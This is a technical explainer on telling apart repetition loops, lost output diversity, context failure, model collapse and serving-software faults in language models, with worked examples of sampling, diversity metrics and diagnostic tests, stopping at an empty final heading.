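# How to Tell Apart Repetition Loops, Lost Diversity, Context Failure and Model Collapse in Language Models

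## What can fail: the weights, the context and the decoding

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, coding assistants and other AI agents, produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Their output can go wrong in ways that look alike from the outside. A reply may repeat one sentence until it reaches the length limit, separate users may receive nearly the same story, or a long session may drift away from its initial instructions. Engineers and researchers describe these faults with overlapping terms, such as repetition loop, mode collapse, context rot and model collapse. The faults have different causes and need different repairs. Changing the settings fixes some of them immediately, but others require retraining the model.

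### How a model produces text

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments of words. Its *weights* are numbers that are set during training and stay the same while the model writes. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models with between 1 billion and 379 billion weights. The *context* is all the text that the model conditions on at a given step: instructions, earlier conversation, documents, and the reply so far.

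From the weights and the context the model computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, which holds about 250,000 tokens in most of the K2-Horizon models. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_w exp(z_w / T)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user or the software sets. A rule called the *sampler* then picks one token. That token joins the context, and the computation repeats. A poor choice at step 50 therefore becomes part of the input at step 51, but it does not change the weights.

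Suppose the context ends in "The cat slept on the" and only six tokens have any probability worth counting.

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.746 | 0.50 | 0.331 |
| floor | 0.187 | 0.25 | 0.234 |
| chair | 0.043 | 0.12 | 0.162 |
| bed | 0.019 | 0.08 | 0.132 |
| roof | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.094 |
| moon | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.047 |

*Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, here "sofa". Sampling instead draws each token at random according to the probabilities, and the *temperature* T controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens. At T = 1, "sofa" is twice as probable as "floor". Halving the temperature squares that ratio, raising it to 4, and doubling the temperature reduces it to its square root, about 1.4.

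Most software also removes improbable tokens before the draw. *Top-p* keeps a token if the combined probability of all more probable tokens is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and T = 1, it keeps "bed", because the three tokens above it add up to 0.87, and removes "roof", because the four above it add up to 0.95. The sampler then rescales the probabilities of the four remaining tokens to sum to one and draws among them. *Min-p* keeps a token if its probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.05, the cutoff in the example is 0.025, so min-p keeps "roof" and removes only "moon". *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which proposed min-p, explains that the cutoff rises and falls with the model's certainty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a fraction of 0.1, where a top token at 0.8 puts the cutoff at 0.08 and a top token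 at 0.05 lowers it to 0.005, which lets many more candidates through.

The order of these operations affects which tokens survive. Applying T = 0.5 before top-p at 0.9 leaves only "sofa" and "floor", whereas truncating first leaves four tokens, which the temperature then reweights. Chen and Wang (2026) note in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that two widely used programs have different defaults. Hugging Face's Transformers library applies temperature first, while llama.cpp truncates first, so the same settings define different samplers. The practical effect can be small. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) reversed the order for top-p and min-p on seven models, and accuracy changed by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. Most default temperatures that La Rosa collected in July 2026 were between 0.6 and 1.0, though Mistral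 suggests 0.15 for its instruction-following models.

Truncation can also affect repetition by making a near-certain token the only candidate. If the probability of "sofa" had been 0.93, top-p at 0.9 would have removed every other token. Many samplers also apply a *penalty*, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, so the sampler's behavior can depend on the context.

### Where the weights come from

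Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. A saved copy of the weights is called a *checkpoint*. The first stage, *pretraining*, uses most of the computing power and trains the model to predict the next token on trillions of tokens of web text, code and scientific writing. *Mid-training* continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more selective collection, and developers often lengthen the usable context at this point. The result of these stages is a *base model*. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the Allen Institute for AI's open model family of that name, lists up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training, and 50 or 100 billion of long-context extension, depending on the model's size.

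*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate demonstrations. Preference optimization pushes it toward responses that a judge rates higher, through either reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable tasks, the model attempts a problem, a program scores the result, and the update reinforces successful attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this last stage, stresses that RL can only reshape attempts the model already makes. Reinforcing some attempts over others can narrow the range of what the model writes.

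The order of these stages varies between models. Olmo 3's assistants go through SFT, then DPO, then RL. The largest K2-Horizon model goes through RL in five separate domains, then its developers merge the resulting weights and finish with SFT. For Apertus 1.5, *Represented but misread* (2026) lists SFT, RL, DPO and a final alignment stage. Finding out which part of post-training damaged a model therefore requires comparing the checkpoints.

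### Where each failure sits

| Failure | Where it sits | Survives a new conversation? | Survives a new sampler? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler fault | The decoding settings | Yes, as long as the settings stay | No |
| Repetition loop | The model's own output in the context, acting together with the weights and the sampler | The loop does not; the tendency to loop may | Sometimes |
| Context failure | The length or content of the context | No, unless the same material returns | Usually |
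| Mode collapse | The weights, through post-training | Yes | Yes, for the most part |
| Model collapse | The weights, through training on text from earlier models | Yes | Yes |

La Rosa's experiments show a clear sampler fault, because accuracy changed with the sampling settings while the weights stayed the same. Thirteen open models answered the same questions at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3, with no truncation. Six of them scored between 17 and 38 points lower at 1.3 on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice exam, mostly because their responses ran to the length limit or never stated an answer. For the fragile models that La Rosa also tested with truncation, the best truncation setting brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7.

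A context failure is caused by the text the model is given. *Context Engineering* (2026) cites a study by Microsoft and Salesforce in which quality fell by 39% when the researchers split a single prompt over several turns, because early, incomplete attempts at an answer stayed in the context and harmed later reasoning. Starting a new conversation with the whole request in one message removes those attempts, but changing the temperature does not.

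Mode collapse is visible only when comparing separate outputs. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) uses a test that asks models for words as unrelated to one another as possible. Across six models, each model's ten most frequent words made up an average of 25.5% of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent in all three model families. Any one of these answers might pass as good on its own. Starting a new conversation does not help, because the outputs are similar across conversations.

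Model collapse is also a failure in the weights, distinguished by the model's training history. A developer trains a model on text that an earlier model generated, perhaps repeating this over several generations, and the resulting model loses rare material or drifts away from human writing. Generated text in the training data does not by itself show that a model has collapsed. About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining data are synthetic, yet its largest model ranks first or second among comparable open models on most of the agent and coding tests that its developers report.

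The repetition loop is hard to place in the table because it can have several causes at once. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centered models, describes "doom loops" in which a model repeats a span until the output budget runs out. Greedy and low-temperature decoding make these loops more frequent, which suggests that the sampler contributes. Each repetition also raises the probability of the next, which suggests that the context contributes. The developers' remedy was a short extra stage of training, which changes the weights. *K2-Horizon* reports that long training on extended tasks makes small models prone to loops. These observations are compatible, so an engineer who finds one cause has no reason to assume that it is the only one.

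### Why the names confuse

"Model collapse" has no agreed meaning even among the people who study it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper with the subtitle "Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think", annotated 28 publications by hand and found eight definitions. Several of them refer to population risk, the average error on real data:

1. Population risk rises catastrophically, though papers often leave "catastrophic" undefined.
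2. Population risk rises at all, compared with training on real data alone.
3. Population risk grows without limit over successive generations of models.
4. Variance shrinks toward zero, so that outputs become nearly identical.
5. The scaling law changes: more data no longer improves the model at the rate that real data would.
6. Modes of the real data, meaning its distinct clusters, disappear or blur into one another.
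7. The tail of the real data disappears, and the model handles only common cases.
8. The model produces material that the real data would never contain.

Definitions 1 to 3 are about error, definition 5 is about the value of additional data, and the rest are about the shape of the distribution. Researchers sometimes call definition 6 "mode collapse", a name from earlier work on image generators.

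Different definitions of collapse can lead to opposite conclusions about the same result. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a dispute over an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, who trained an image generator partly on generated pictures. Its error score doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same figure that the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. The definition can also change within a single paper. Shumailov and colleagues, whose 2023 work made the term famous, defined collapse through vanishing tails and blurred modes. In their language-model experiment, however, the error on real text settled at 12.5% to 50% above its starting level, and they concluded that the model had collapsed because later generations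 produced text that the original model never would.

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) observes that the field still lacks a general definition of model collapse. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, define it broadly as a decline in performance as developers train successive models on more and more generated data. They distinguish it from "neural collapse", an orderly and often beneficial arrangement of features that appears late in classifier training.

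"Mode collapse" can refer to two different problems. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, ICML 2026) uses the term for looping and fading variety within one long output. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) uses it for a model that reinforcement learning has narrowed to a small range of high-scoring answers, a loss that can't be detected by scoring answers individually. Du and Tanaka-Ishii raised the share of runs without collapse from 8% to 56% at temperature 0.7 by damping part of the model's internal state during generation, without changing its weights. This is little evidence that a similar method would restore variety that training has removed.

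Terms for context failure are no more consistent. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) uses "context rot" for declining performance as the context fills up, while *Context Engineering* uses it to cover several faults, including errors that enter the context and then reproduce themselves. *Knowledge Activation* uses "context collapse" for the loss of detail through repeated rewriting, but Ott (2026), in *Context Collapse*, uses it for a context that deteriorates during long reasoning.

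From here on, *mode collapse* means a loss of variety, caused by post-training, across separate outputs. *Model collapse* means damage to the weights from training on text generated by earlier models, over one or more generations. This does not include the setting of *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), in which a model with fixed weights repeatedly rewrites its own output. In a *repetition loop*, a model keeps repeating itself within one output. *Context failure* is any decline that is caused by the length or content of the context and disappears when the context is replaced.

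### Changing one thing at a time

The weights, context and sampler together determine how probable each output is. The *single-factor test* is to run the model again with one of the three changed and the other two held fixed. If the fault disappears, the changed factor contributed to it; otherwise, that particular change was not enough to remove it.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, applied this to a small reasoning model trained on the outputs of a larger teacher model. On a competition problem, with greedy decoding, the small model ended up repeating one statement endlessly. The researchers cut the text just before the final loop and had the teacher continue from there, also with greedy decoding. The teacher did not loop and made substantial progress on the problem. The context and decoding method were the same, so the difference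 came from the weights.

But the sampler also mattered. In the same study, a higher temperature removed most of the looping without any change to the weights. When a fault needs several conditions at once, changing any one of them will fix it, so a fix does not identify a unique cause. It helps to check what problems remain afterward. At high temperatures, the small models still wrote much longer answers than the teacher, which led Pipis and colleagues to call temperature a stopgap for errors left by training.

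Swapping the weights reveals more when the two models are closely related. A teacher and its student differ in size and in much of their training, so swapping them cannot show which stage did the damage. La Rosa compared two more closely related models, Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which share a base model and differ only in post-training. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro and Llama lost 38. The weights can therefore affect how severe a sampler fault is. Checkpoints published after every training stage, as in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and *K2-Horizon*, allow comparisons between even more closely related models. Users of a closed model can change the context and some of the sampler's settings, but they seldom have access to an earlier checkpoint.

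In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran every Olmo 3 checkpoint at temperature 0.6, including the base model, whose recommended temperature is 1.0, so that sampler settings would not explain differences in variety between the base model and the assistant. They also suspected that writing out a chain of reasoning before each answer might itself restrict the answers, so they put an empty reasoning block into the context to make the same weights answer directly. Accuracy fell and, apart from slight gains on two tasks, variety did not recover, which suggests that the weights, rather than the reasoning format, had reduced it.

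An edit to the context needs its own control, because any edit might disturb the output. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) describes a control for factual errors. The experimenter replaces the first wrong statement in a response with the correct fact and regenerates the rest, then repeats the test using a different wrong fact as the replacement. The content of the edit explains the improvement only if the true replacement helps more than the false one.

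Unless decoding is greedy, two runs with the same weights, context and decoding settings will differ, so a loop in the first run may be absent from the second by chance. Pipis and colleagues drew 20 responses for each combination of problem, model and temperature, and Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 for each prompt, to compare rates instead of single outputs.

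## Measuring the symptom before looking for the cause

A single-factor test compares two rates or two scores, so its result depends on what they measure. Calling a model "repetitive" can mean three different things. A model that answers questions about birds might write "the robin is a small bird" forty times in one reply. It might suggest a robin to every user who asks for a bird to draw. Or it might describe common birds well, in varied words, but no longer be able to describe rare ones such as the kakapo. Each of these faults can occur without the other two, so each needs its own measurement.

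| What to measure | What it requires | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition inside one output | Single outputs, and many of them to estimate a rate | Repetition loops, whatever their cause |
| Sameness across outputs to one prompt | Several outputs for each prompt | Mode collapse, model collapse, or sampler settings that leave too few candidates |
| Loss of rare content across prompts | Many prompts, and a reference list or text that contains rare material | Model collapse, and sometimes narrowing by post-training |

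A good score on one row is not evidence about another. Karouzos and colleagues, for example, computed diversity scores for each prompt separately and then averaged them, so a model that used the same sixteen plots for every prompt would score well. They also cite earlier work in which RLHF reduced variety both within and across prompts, so narrowing across prompts does not by itself indicate model collapse.

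### Detecting loops

Loop detectors usually count *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive tokens or words. Pipis and colleagues counted a response as looping if any 30-gram appeared in it at least 20 times, or at least 10 times for models that write shorter answers. Chen and Wang required a span of at least 4 tokens to occur at least 5 times in a row and to cover at least 60 tokens. *Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024), a study of the parts of a network that respond to repeated text, used a looser rule that required the same 10-gram to appear three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens.

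These rules detect a loop at very different points. If a model starts repeating a 12-token sentence, its output meets Hiraoka and Inui's rule after 34 tokens, because the third copy of the 10-gram starts at token 25. It meets Chen and Wang's rule after five copies, or 60 tokens. It meets the 30-gram rule only after 258 tokens, because the twentieth copy of the 30-gram starts 228 tokens after the first. The 30-gram rule would therefore miss a 200-token response made up entirely of this loop.

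Stricter thresholds miss short loops, but looser ones produce false alarms. Pipis and colleagues found that requiring 30 occurrences instead of 20, or a 40-gram instead of a 30-gram, changed their looping rates by at most four percentage points. When they accepted any 10-gram that appeared 10 times, the rate for one large model rose from 4% to 49%. They read the additional cases and found that nearly all were harmless, such as a solution that kept using the same mathematical expression. The loose rule also made a real difference between models look smaller. A small model trained on the large model's outputs looped 7.5 times as often as the large one under the strict rule, but only 1.7 times as often under the loose rule.

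The rules also differ on whether the copies must be adjacent. A contract with the same 30-token clause in twenty separate sections meets Pipis and colleagues' 30-gram rule but not Chen and Wang's. A list that repeats one entry under a rising number does not meet Chen and Wang's rule, because the number makes every copy different. It also does not meet the 30-gram rule if fewer than 30 tokens separate the numbers. No count of this kind can distinguish a fault from repetition that the user asked for.

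Exact matching also misses loops in which a model repeats an idea in different words. Before the endless loop that Pipis and colleagues' teacher model escaped, the small model had repeatedly reworded its explanation that the two letters of each pair go in alphabetical order. On another problem, it repeated the same mistaken argument five more times before trying something else. A low looping rate is therefore more convincing if someone has also read a sample of the outputs that the detector didn't flag.

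A useful record of each loop includes where it began and whether it ended before the token limit. Hiraoka and Inui place the start at the second appearance of the repeated sequence. An experimenter needs the starting position to rerun the model from just before the loop.

### Counting distinct phrases

The simplest measure of variety is the fraction of n-grams that are distinct, often called *Distinct-n*:

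Distinct-n = U / T

T is the total number of n-grams and U is the number of distinct ones. The thirteen words "the cat sat down the cat sat down the cat sat down the" contain ten 4-grams, but only four distinct ones, so the score is 0.4.

The score depends on which texts are counted together. If three identical outputs each contain ten 4-grams, all different, each output scores 1.0 alone, but together they score 10/30, or 0.33. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) combines ten outputs to the same prompt, while *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026), which studies models trained repeatedly on their own text, combines 800 outputs to different prompts. A combined score falls if the outputs resemble each other or if a few of them loop. Running a loop detector on each output separates the two cases.

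Length is another problem, because a longer text has more opportunities to reuse common phrases. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) compared responses of different lengths from several dialogue and social media datasets, and found that the score fell roughly in a straight line as length increased. Its remedy was *expectation-adjusted distinct* (EAD), which divides the number of different n-grams by the number to expect from random drawing:

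EAD = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

V is the number of possible items. For a writer who picks phrases at random from a stock of ten, V is 10. Ten picks give 6.5 different phrases on average, and twenty give 8.8. The plain fraction of different phrases falls from 0.65 to 0.44 even though the writer's habits haven't changed. EAD is 1 both times. A writer who used only four different phrases in ten picks would have an EAD of 4/6.5, or 0.61. Ten different phrases in ten picks would give 1.54, which is why Karouzos and colleagues cap the score at 1.

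Researchers also disagree about how to define V. Karouzos and colleagues set it to the size of the model's vocabulary for every n from 1 to 5 and average the results. *Beyond Surface Alignment* raises the vocabulary size to the power n. For example, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens might produce a set of outputs with 100,000 4-grams, 60,000 of them different. If V is 100,000, random drawing would give about 63,000 different 4-grams, so EAD is 0.95. If V is 100,000 to the fourth power, random drawing would almost never repeat a 4-gram, so EAD is 0.60, the plain fraction of different 4-grams with no correction for length. EAD values from two papers are comparable only if both define V in the same way.

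### Measuring variety of meaning

Counting phrases cannot show that two differently worded stories have the same plot. For this, researchers use an *embedding* model, a separate network that turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. For K outputs with vectors e_1 to e_K, the *mean pairwise distance* is

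D = 1 − (2 / (K(K − 1))) × Σ_{i<j} cos(e_i, e_j)

Four outputs can be compared two at a time in six ways. If they form two pairs of identical outputs, and the pairs are unrelated to each other, two of those comparisons give a cosine of 1 and four give 0. The average cosine is 1/3, so D is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

The *Vendi score* turns the same cosines into a number of distinct answers. *The Vendi Score* (2022), which introduced it, defines it as the exponential of an entropy. The calculation arranges the cosines in a K × K matrix, divides every entry by K, and finds the eigenvalues λ_i, which are never negative and add up to 1:

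VS = exp(−Σ_i λ_i ln λ_i)

In the example, the matrix consists of two blocks, one for each pair, and each block has eigenvalues of 1/2 and 0. The entropy is ln 2, so the score is 2. If three outputs were identical and the fourth unrelated, the nonzero eigenvalues would be 3/4 and 1/4, and the score would be about 1.75. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that a set with score v is as diverse as v completely dissimilar items. The score ranges from 1 to the number of items.

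The Vendi score is easier to compare between experiments of different sizes. With sixteen outputs split evenly between two unrelated answers, it is still 2, but the mean pairwise distance falls from 0.67 to 0.53 because a larger share of the pairs match. Karouzos and colleagues point out that the two measures should be expected to agree when they use the same cosines, so they are not independent evidence.

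Embeddings can also place opposite opinions close together, because they share a subject and much of their wording. Karouzos and colleagues therefore added a classifier that estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. Their score is 0 if all outputs imply each other, 1 if they are neutral, and above 1 if contradictions predominate. On PRISM, a set of questions about contested values, embedding distance fell from 0.41 in the base model to 0.09 in the final reasoning model, but the contradiction score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04. The answers became much more alike in wording and subject but still contradicted each other. The researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of opinions or an inconsistent model.

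### Perplexity and rare content

None of these measures shows whether the text makes sense. *Perplexity* gives an indication, by measuring how well a language model predicts a text of N tokens:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ_i ln p_i)

Here p_i is the probability the model gave to token i. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.83, as if the model were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step.

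To check generated text for incoherence, an experimenter measures its perplexity with a reference model, which must stay the same throughout. Liu and Han used GPT-2-large, an older and fairly small model. High perplexity can mean nonsense, but it can also mean program code, another language or a specialized vocabulary that the reference model predicts poorly. Low perplexity does not guarantee good text either. A response with ten ordinary tokens at probability 0.02, followed by ninety looping tokens at probability 0.99, has a perplexity of about 1.5, much lower than a fluent paragraph would have.

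Perplexity can also be measured in the other direction, by having the model under test score human text. In this method, called *teacher forcing*, the experimenter feeds in a fixed text and reads off the probability of each token, without sampling from the model. It is the more direct way to look for lost rare content. Suppose a fact used to appear in one output out of 1,000. A set of 800 outputs would miss it 45% of the time even if nothing had changed, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,000 outputs. Teacher forcing would show immediately if the fact's probability had fallen to a tenth of its earlier value. The text must contain enough rare material, and the experimenter should score that material separately because common words dominate the average.

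### When the scores disagree

Karouzos and colleagues' results on creative writing show how misleading one score can be. Between the base model and the final reasoning model, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, which suggests that the stories became far more varied. But embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score from 6.9 to 2.6, which suggests the opposite. The researchers conclude that the trained model expresses much the same content in varied wording. Part of the rise in EAD may also come from reduced repetition within each story, which the score includes. A base model that repeated itself would have scored low even if its stories differed from one another.

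Rewarding varied wording does not reliably produce varied ideas. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes a training method that rewards answers for being both good and different in meaning, using a classifier to judge the difference. When the researchers replaced the classifier with a count of distinct 4-grams, general quality stayed about the same, but the model did significantly worse on a test of semantic variety. Its first-attempt accuracy on competition mathematics was lower than with no diversity reward.

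Liu and Han found a case in which a model's output broke down completely while its 4-gram score stayed high. In each round, they had a model generate text and trained a fresh copy of the original weights on it. After two rounds, Granite-3.3-2B was producing word salad with a perplexity of nearly 670. After three, 93% of its outputs contained long runs of symbols. Its fraction of distinct 4-grams stayed near 1 throughout because each piece of nonsense was different. Two Qwen models drifted into word lists and changes of language, and their perplexity rose to 2.6 and 3.5 times its initial value.

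The researchers noticed this because they also tracked perplexity and *embedding drift*, the distance between the average embedding of the current outputs and that of the first round. Drift compares only averages, so it can rise while variety stays the same.

Errors can also inflate semantic variety. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the outputs of Karouzos and colleagues' base model had an embedding distance of 0.41, but the 18% of outputs that were correct had a distance of only 0.12. Most of the apparent variety came from mistakes, so a model that stopped making them would look less diverse.

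A reasonable minimum is therefore one measure from each group: a loop detector on single outputs, a phrase count and an embedding measure across outputs to the same prompt, and perplexity under a fixed reference model. If the model may have lost rare content, the minimum also includes a teacher-forced evaluation on human text.

### What to record

A later test can change one factor only if the experimenter knows what all the others were. The record should contain:

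- the prompts, and the full context as the model received it, including hidden instructions, formatting markers, retrieved documents and earlier turns;
- the temperature, truncation and penalty settings, the order in which the software applies them, and the token limit;
- the random seeds, and whether each request had its own;
- the name and version of the software that ran the model, and the hardware;
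- the exact checkpoint, including any compression of its weights;
- the number of outputs per prompt, the raw outputs, and the reason each one stopped;
- the definition and thresholds of every measure, and any text removed before scoring.

Liu and Han report their generation settings: version 0.10.2 of the vLLM engine, temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, two repetition penalties and a limit of 128 new tokens. The token limit affects which detectors are usable. A 12-token loop, for example, needs 258 tokens to meet Pipis and colleagues' rule, so it could not be detected in a 128-token output. Seeds also matter, because using a single seed for a whole batch can by itself make the outputs alike. Karouzos and colleagues scored the diversity of the final answers only, so a loop confined to the reasoning would not have affected their scores.

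Sampler settings can change a diversity score without any change to the weights. Switching the base model to the lower temperature that Karouzos and colleagues chose, and raising top-p from 0.7 to 0.95, reduced its EAD by 18% on average, its embedding distance by 11% and its contradiction score by 3%. The effects varied widely between tasks. Embedding distance fell by about a third on one set of programming problems and rose by 10% on one set of news summaries.

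### How much a difference can show

If 2 out of 20 responses loop, the observed rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. If none of the 20 loop, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 20%, you need about 200 independent responses in each group.

Responses to the same prompt are not fully independent. Pipis and colleagues generated 20 responses to each of 60 competition problems, for a total of 1,200 per model and temperature. With greedy decoding, the 20 responses to a problem are nearly identical, so the effective sample size is closer to 60. In Chen and Wang's experiments, 62 of the 109 loops that remained under one repetition penalty came from three prompts. Adding prompts usually provides more information than adding responses to the same prompts, and the analysis should treat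 the prompt as the unit when calculating uncertainty.

Sample size also limits diversity scores. According to *The Vendi Score*, the error of an estimated Vendi score shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of outputs, so halving the error takes four times as many outputs. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) found that fewer than 10,000 samples are enough for convergence if the similarity measure has a finite number of dimensions, as the cosine similarity of fixed-length embeddings does. With a Gaussian similarity measure, which has infinitely many dimensions, the score did not converge at these sample sizes. A sample of 16 outputs per prompt can never score above 16, however varied the model is. Samples of this size can be used to compare two models under equal conditions, but not to estimate how many different answers a model could give.

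Collecting more outputs from a model doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. When Liu and Han repeated a training run with the same seed, the fraction of distinct 4-grams after three rounds differed by up to 0.017, and by up to 0.07 when the repeat was on a different computing cluster. A gap of 0.05 between two models trained on different clusters could therefore come from the clusters alone, so it is weak evidence of any other cause. Liu and Han also used only one training run for most of their conditions. Scoring 800 outputs measures that one model precisely, but estimating how much the result varies would require more training runs.

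## Ruling out the serving software and the settings

The *serving software* loads the weights, turns the user's messages into tokens, runs the network on many requests at once and applies the sampler. A fault in it can cause the same symptoms as any of the other failures, even when the weights are sound. If the server ignores the requested temperature and decodes greedily, users who ask for a story all get nearly the same one, as in mode collapse. If it drops part of the conversation, the model replies without that information, as in a context failure. If it miscalculates the probabilities, the output may become a loop or nonsense that resembles model collapse. Checking the software requires no training and often only a few thousand tokens of output, so it makes sense to do it first.

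Such faults often give no error message. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025), which covers five serving programs, found that over 35% of bugs caused no crash. In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 70 resolved silent faults in two popular programs, vLLM and SGLang. The most common symptom, at 44%, was plausible text with lower accuracy, but some faults produced loops or gibberish. About 31% of the causes lay in the serving logic, 26% in the model's definition or configuration, 24% in low-level GPU code and 19% in rounding. One fault cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a commonsense test by nearly 30%. Developers misdiagnosed the fault for months before they found that vLLM was restricting every layer to nearby text, when only some layers should have been restricted.

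### Comparing with a reference implementation

The most informative check is to run the same weights through a second program, usually Hugging Face's Transformers, which is slower but simpler. The experimenter feeds the same text to both programs and compares the log-probability of each token. If the serving program gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the second program gives it 0.51, the log-probabilities differ by 0.02, which could easily be rounding error. If the second program gives it 0.05, the difference is 2.3, which suggests a fault or a mismatch in the tokens or weights they loaded.

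Close agreement shows that the production system calculates the probabilities correctly for that text, but it does not test the sampler, which is not used when the text is fixed. The comparison can also miss faults that occur only during generation, because the software processes a given text in parallel but generates new text one token at a time, often with different low-level code.

To cover these gaps, the production system can write the text and the reference can score it. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, measure the disagreement at each token as

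δ = max_i (z_i + T g_i) − (z_c + T g_c)

Here z_i is the reference's logit for token i, c is the token that production chose, T is the temperature and g_i is a random number. Many serving programs sample by adding these random numbers to the logits and choosing the token with the largest total. If both programs use the same seed, they should nearly always choose the same token, which makes δ zero. At temperature zero the random numbers have no effect, so the programs don't need to share a seed. This method needed no more than 300 tokens to detect weights compressed to 4 bits, and typically 1,000 to 5,000 to detect a subtler change, compression of the model's stored intermediate results.

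Averages can hide a rare fault. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a sampler that, on 1% of tokens, ignored the probabilities and picked one of the top two at random. For one model, the average δ did not reveal the fault, but counting only scores above the 99.99th percentile separated faulty from sound samples perfectly at 10,000 tokens.

Both comparisons require access to the weights. Users of a closed model can instead send the same prompts through another cloud platform that offers it. If both platforms run the same version with the same settings, a difference in the outputs would point to the serving software.

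### The template, the end token and the stop conditions

A *chat template* arranges the messages in the format that the model learned in post-training, with special tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends. You can check it by printing the tokens that production sends to the model and comparing them with the output of the developer's template. This also shows whether the software has silently cut a long input. The comparison has to start from the original messages, because feeding identical tokens to two programs cannot reveal a template error.

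Small differences in format can change a model's results. Gu and colleagues traced a drop in Gemma 3's accuracy on school mathematics to a missing token at the start of the text. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, using greedy answers to 2,000 prompts. Three companies' outputs diverged more from the reference than the other two's. Two of the three used an older template with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the divergence. The researchers therefore treated a high divergence score as evidence of a different configuration, not necessarily of a worse model.

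The model finishes an answer by producing an end token, which the software must recognize. Many chat models have one token for the end of a turn and another for the end of the whole text. If the server stops only at the second, the model may complete its answer and then repeat it or invent the user's next message. A stop condition that matches ordinary text causes the opposite problem and cuts answers short.

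Teacher forcing can show whether the serving software is the cause. Suppose an answer was complete after 200 tokens but the output ran to the token limit. If the end token had a probability of 0.95 at that point, and the same thing happens in most outputs, the software is probably blocking or ignoring the token. If the probability was 0.001, the cause lies in the weights or the context, which includes the template.

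### The settings that reached the sampler

A request may pass through several programs before it reaches the sampler, and any of them can drop or replace a setting. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a system that explained banking code and kept repeating itself until it reached the token limit. Jobs that normally took 28 minutes took up to 160. While testing remedies, the engineers found that FastChat, the program in front of vLLM, was not passing on the sampling settings correctly. They sent the settings in a separate field of the request, and they recommend logging the values that the serving program actually uses. Without that check, an experimenter could change the temperature, see no effect and wrongly conclude that the sampler had nothing to do with the fault.

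If the logs are unavailable, you can count sampled tokens instead. In the earlier example, "sofa" followed "The cat slept on the" with a probability of 0.50 at temperature 1 and 0.746 at temperature 0.5. In 200 independent requests for one token, "sofa" should therefore appear about 100 times at temperature 1 and 149 times at temperature 0.5, with a standard deviation of 6 or 7. If the request specified a temperature of 1 and "sofa" appears 150 times, the server is probably using a lower temperature. If "sofa" appears all 200 times, the server is probably decoding greedily.

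### Other hardware and other batch sizes

Servers process requests in groups, and the size of a group is called the *batch size*. They also divide large models among several chips. The low-level code often depends on the batch size and how the model is divided, so a fault may appear in only one configuration. Gu and colleagues list a case in which a small Qwen model produced garbled text when SGLang split it across two GPUs.

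The experimenter should therefore rerun the same prompts alone and in a large batch, on another type of chip, and with optional optimizations turned off. If the symptom appears in only some of these setups, the software or hardware is causing it, even if an earlier comparison with the reference program showed no problem. If the
symptom is equally frequent in all of them and in the reference program, with the correct template and settings, a serving fault is unlikely.

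### Three documented incidents

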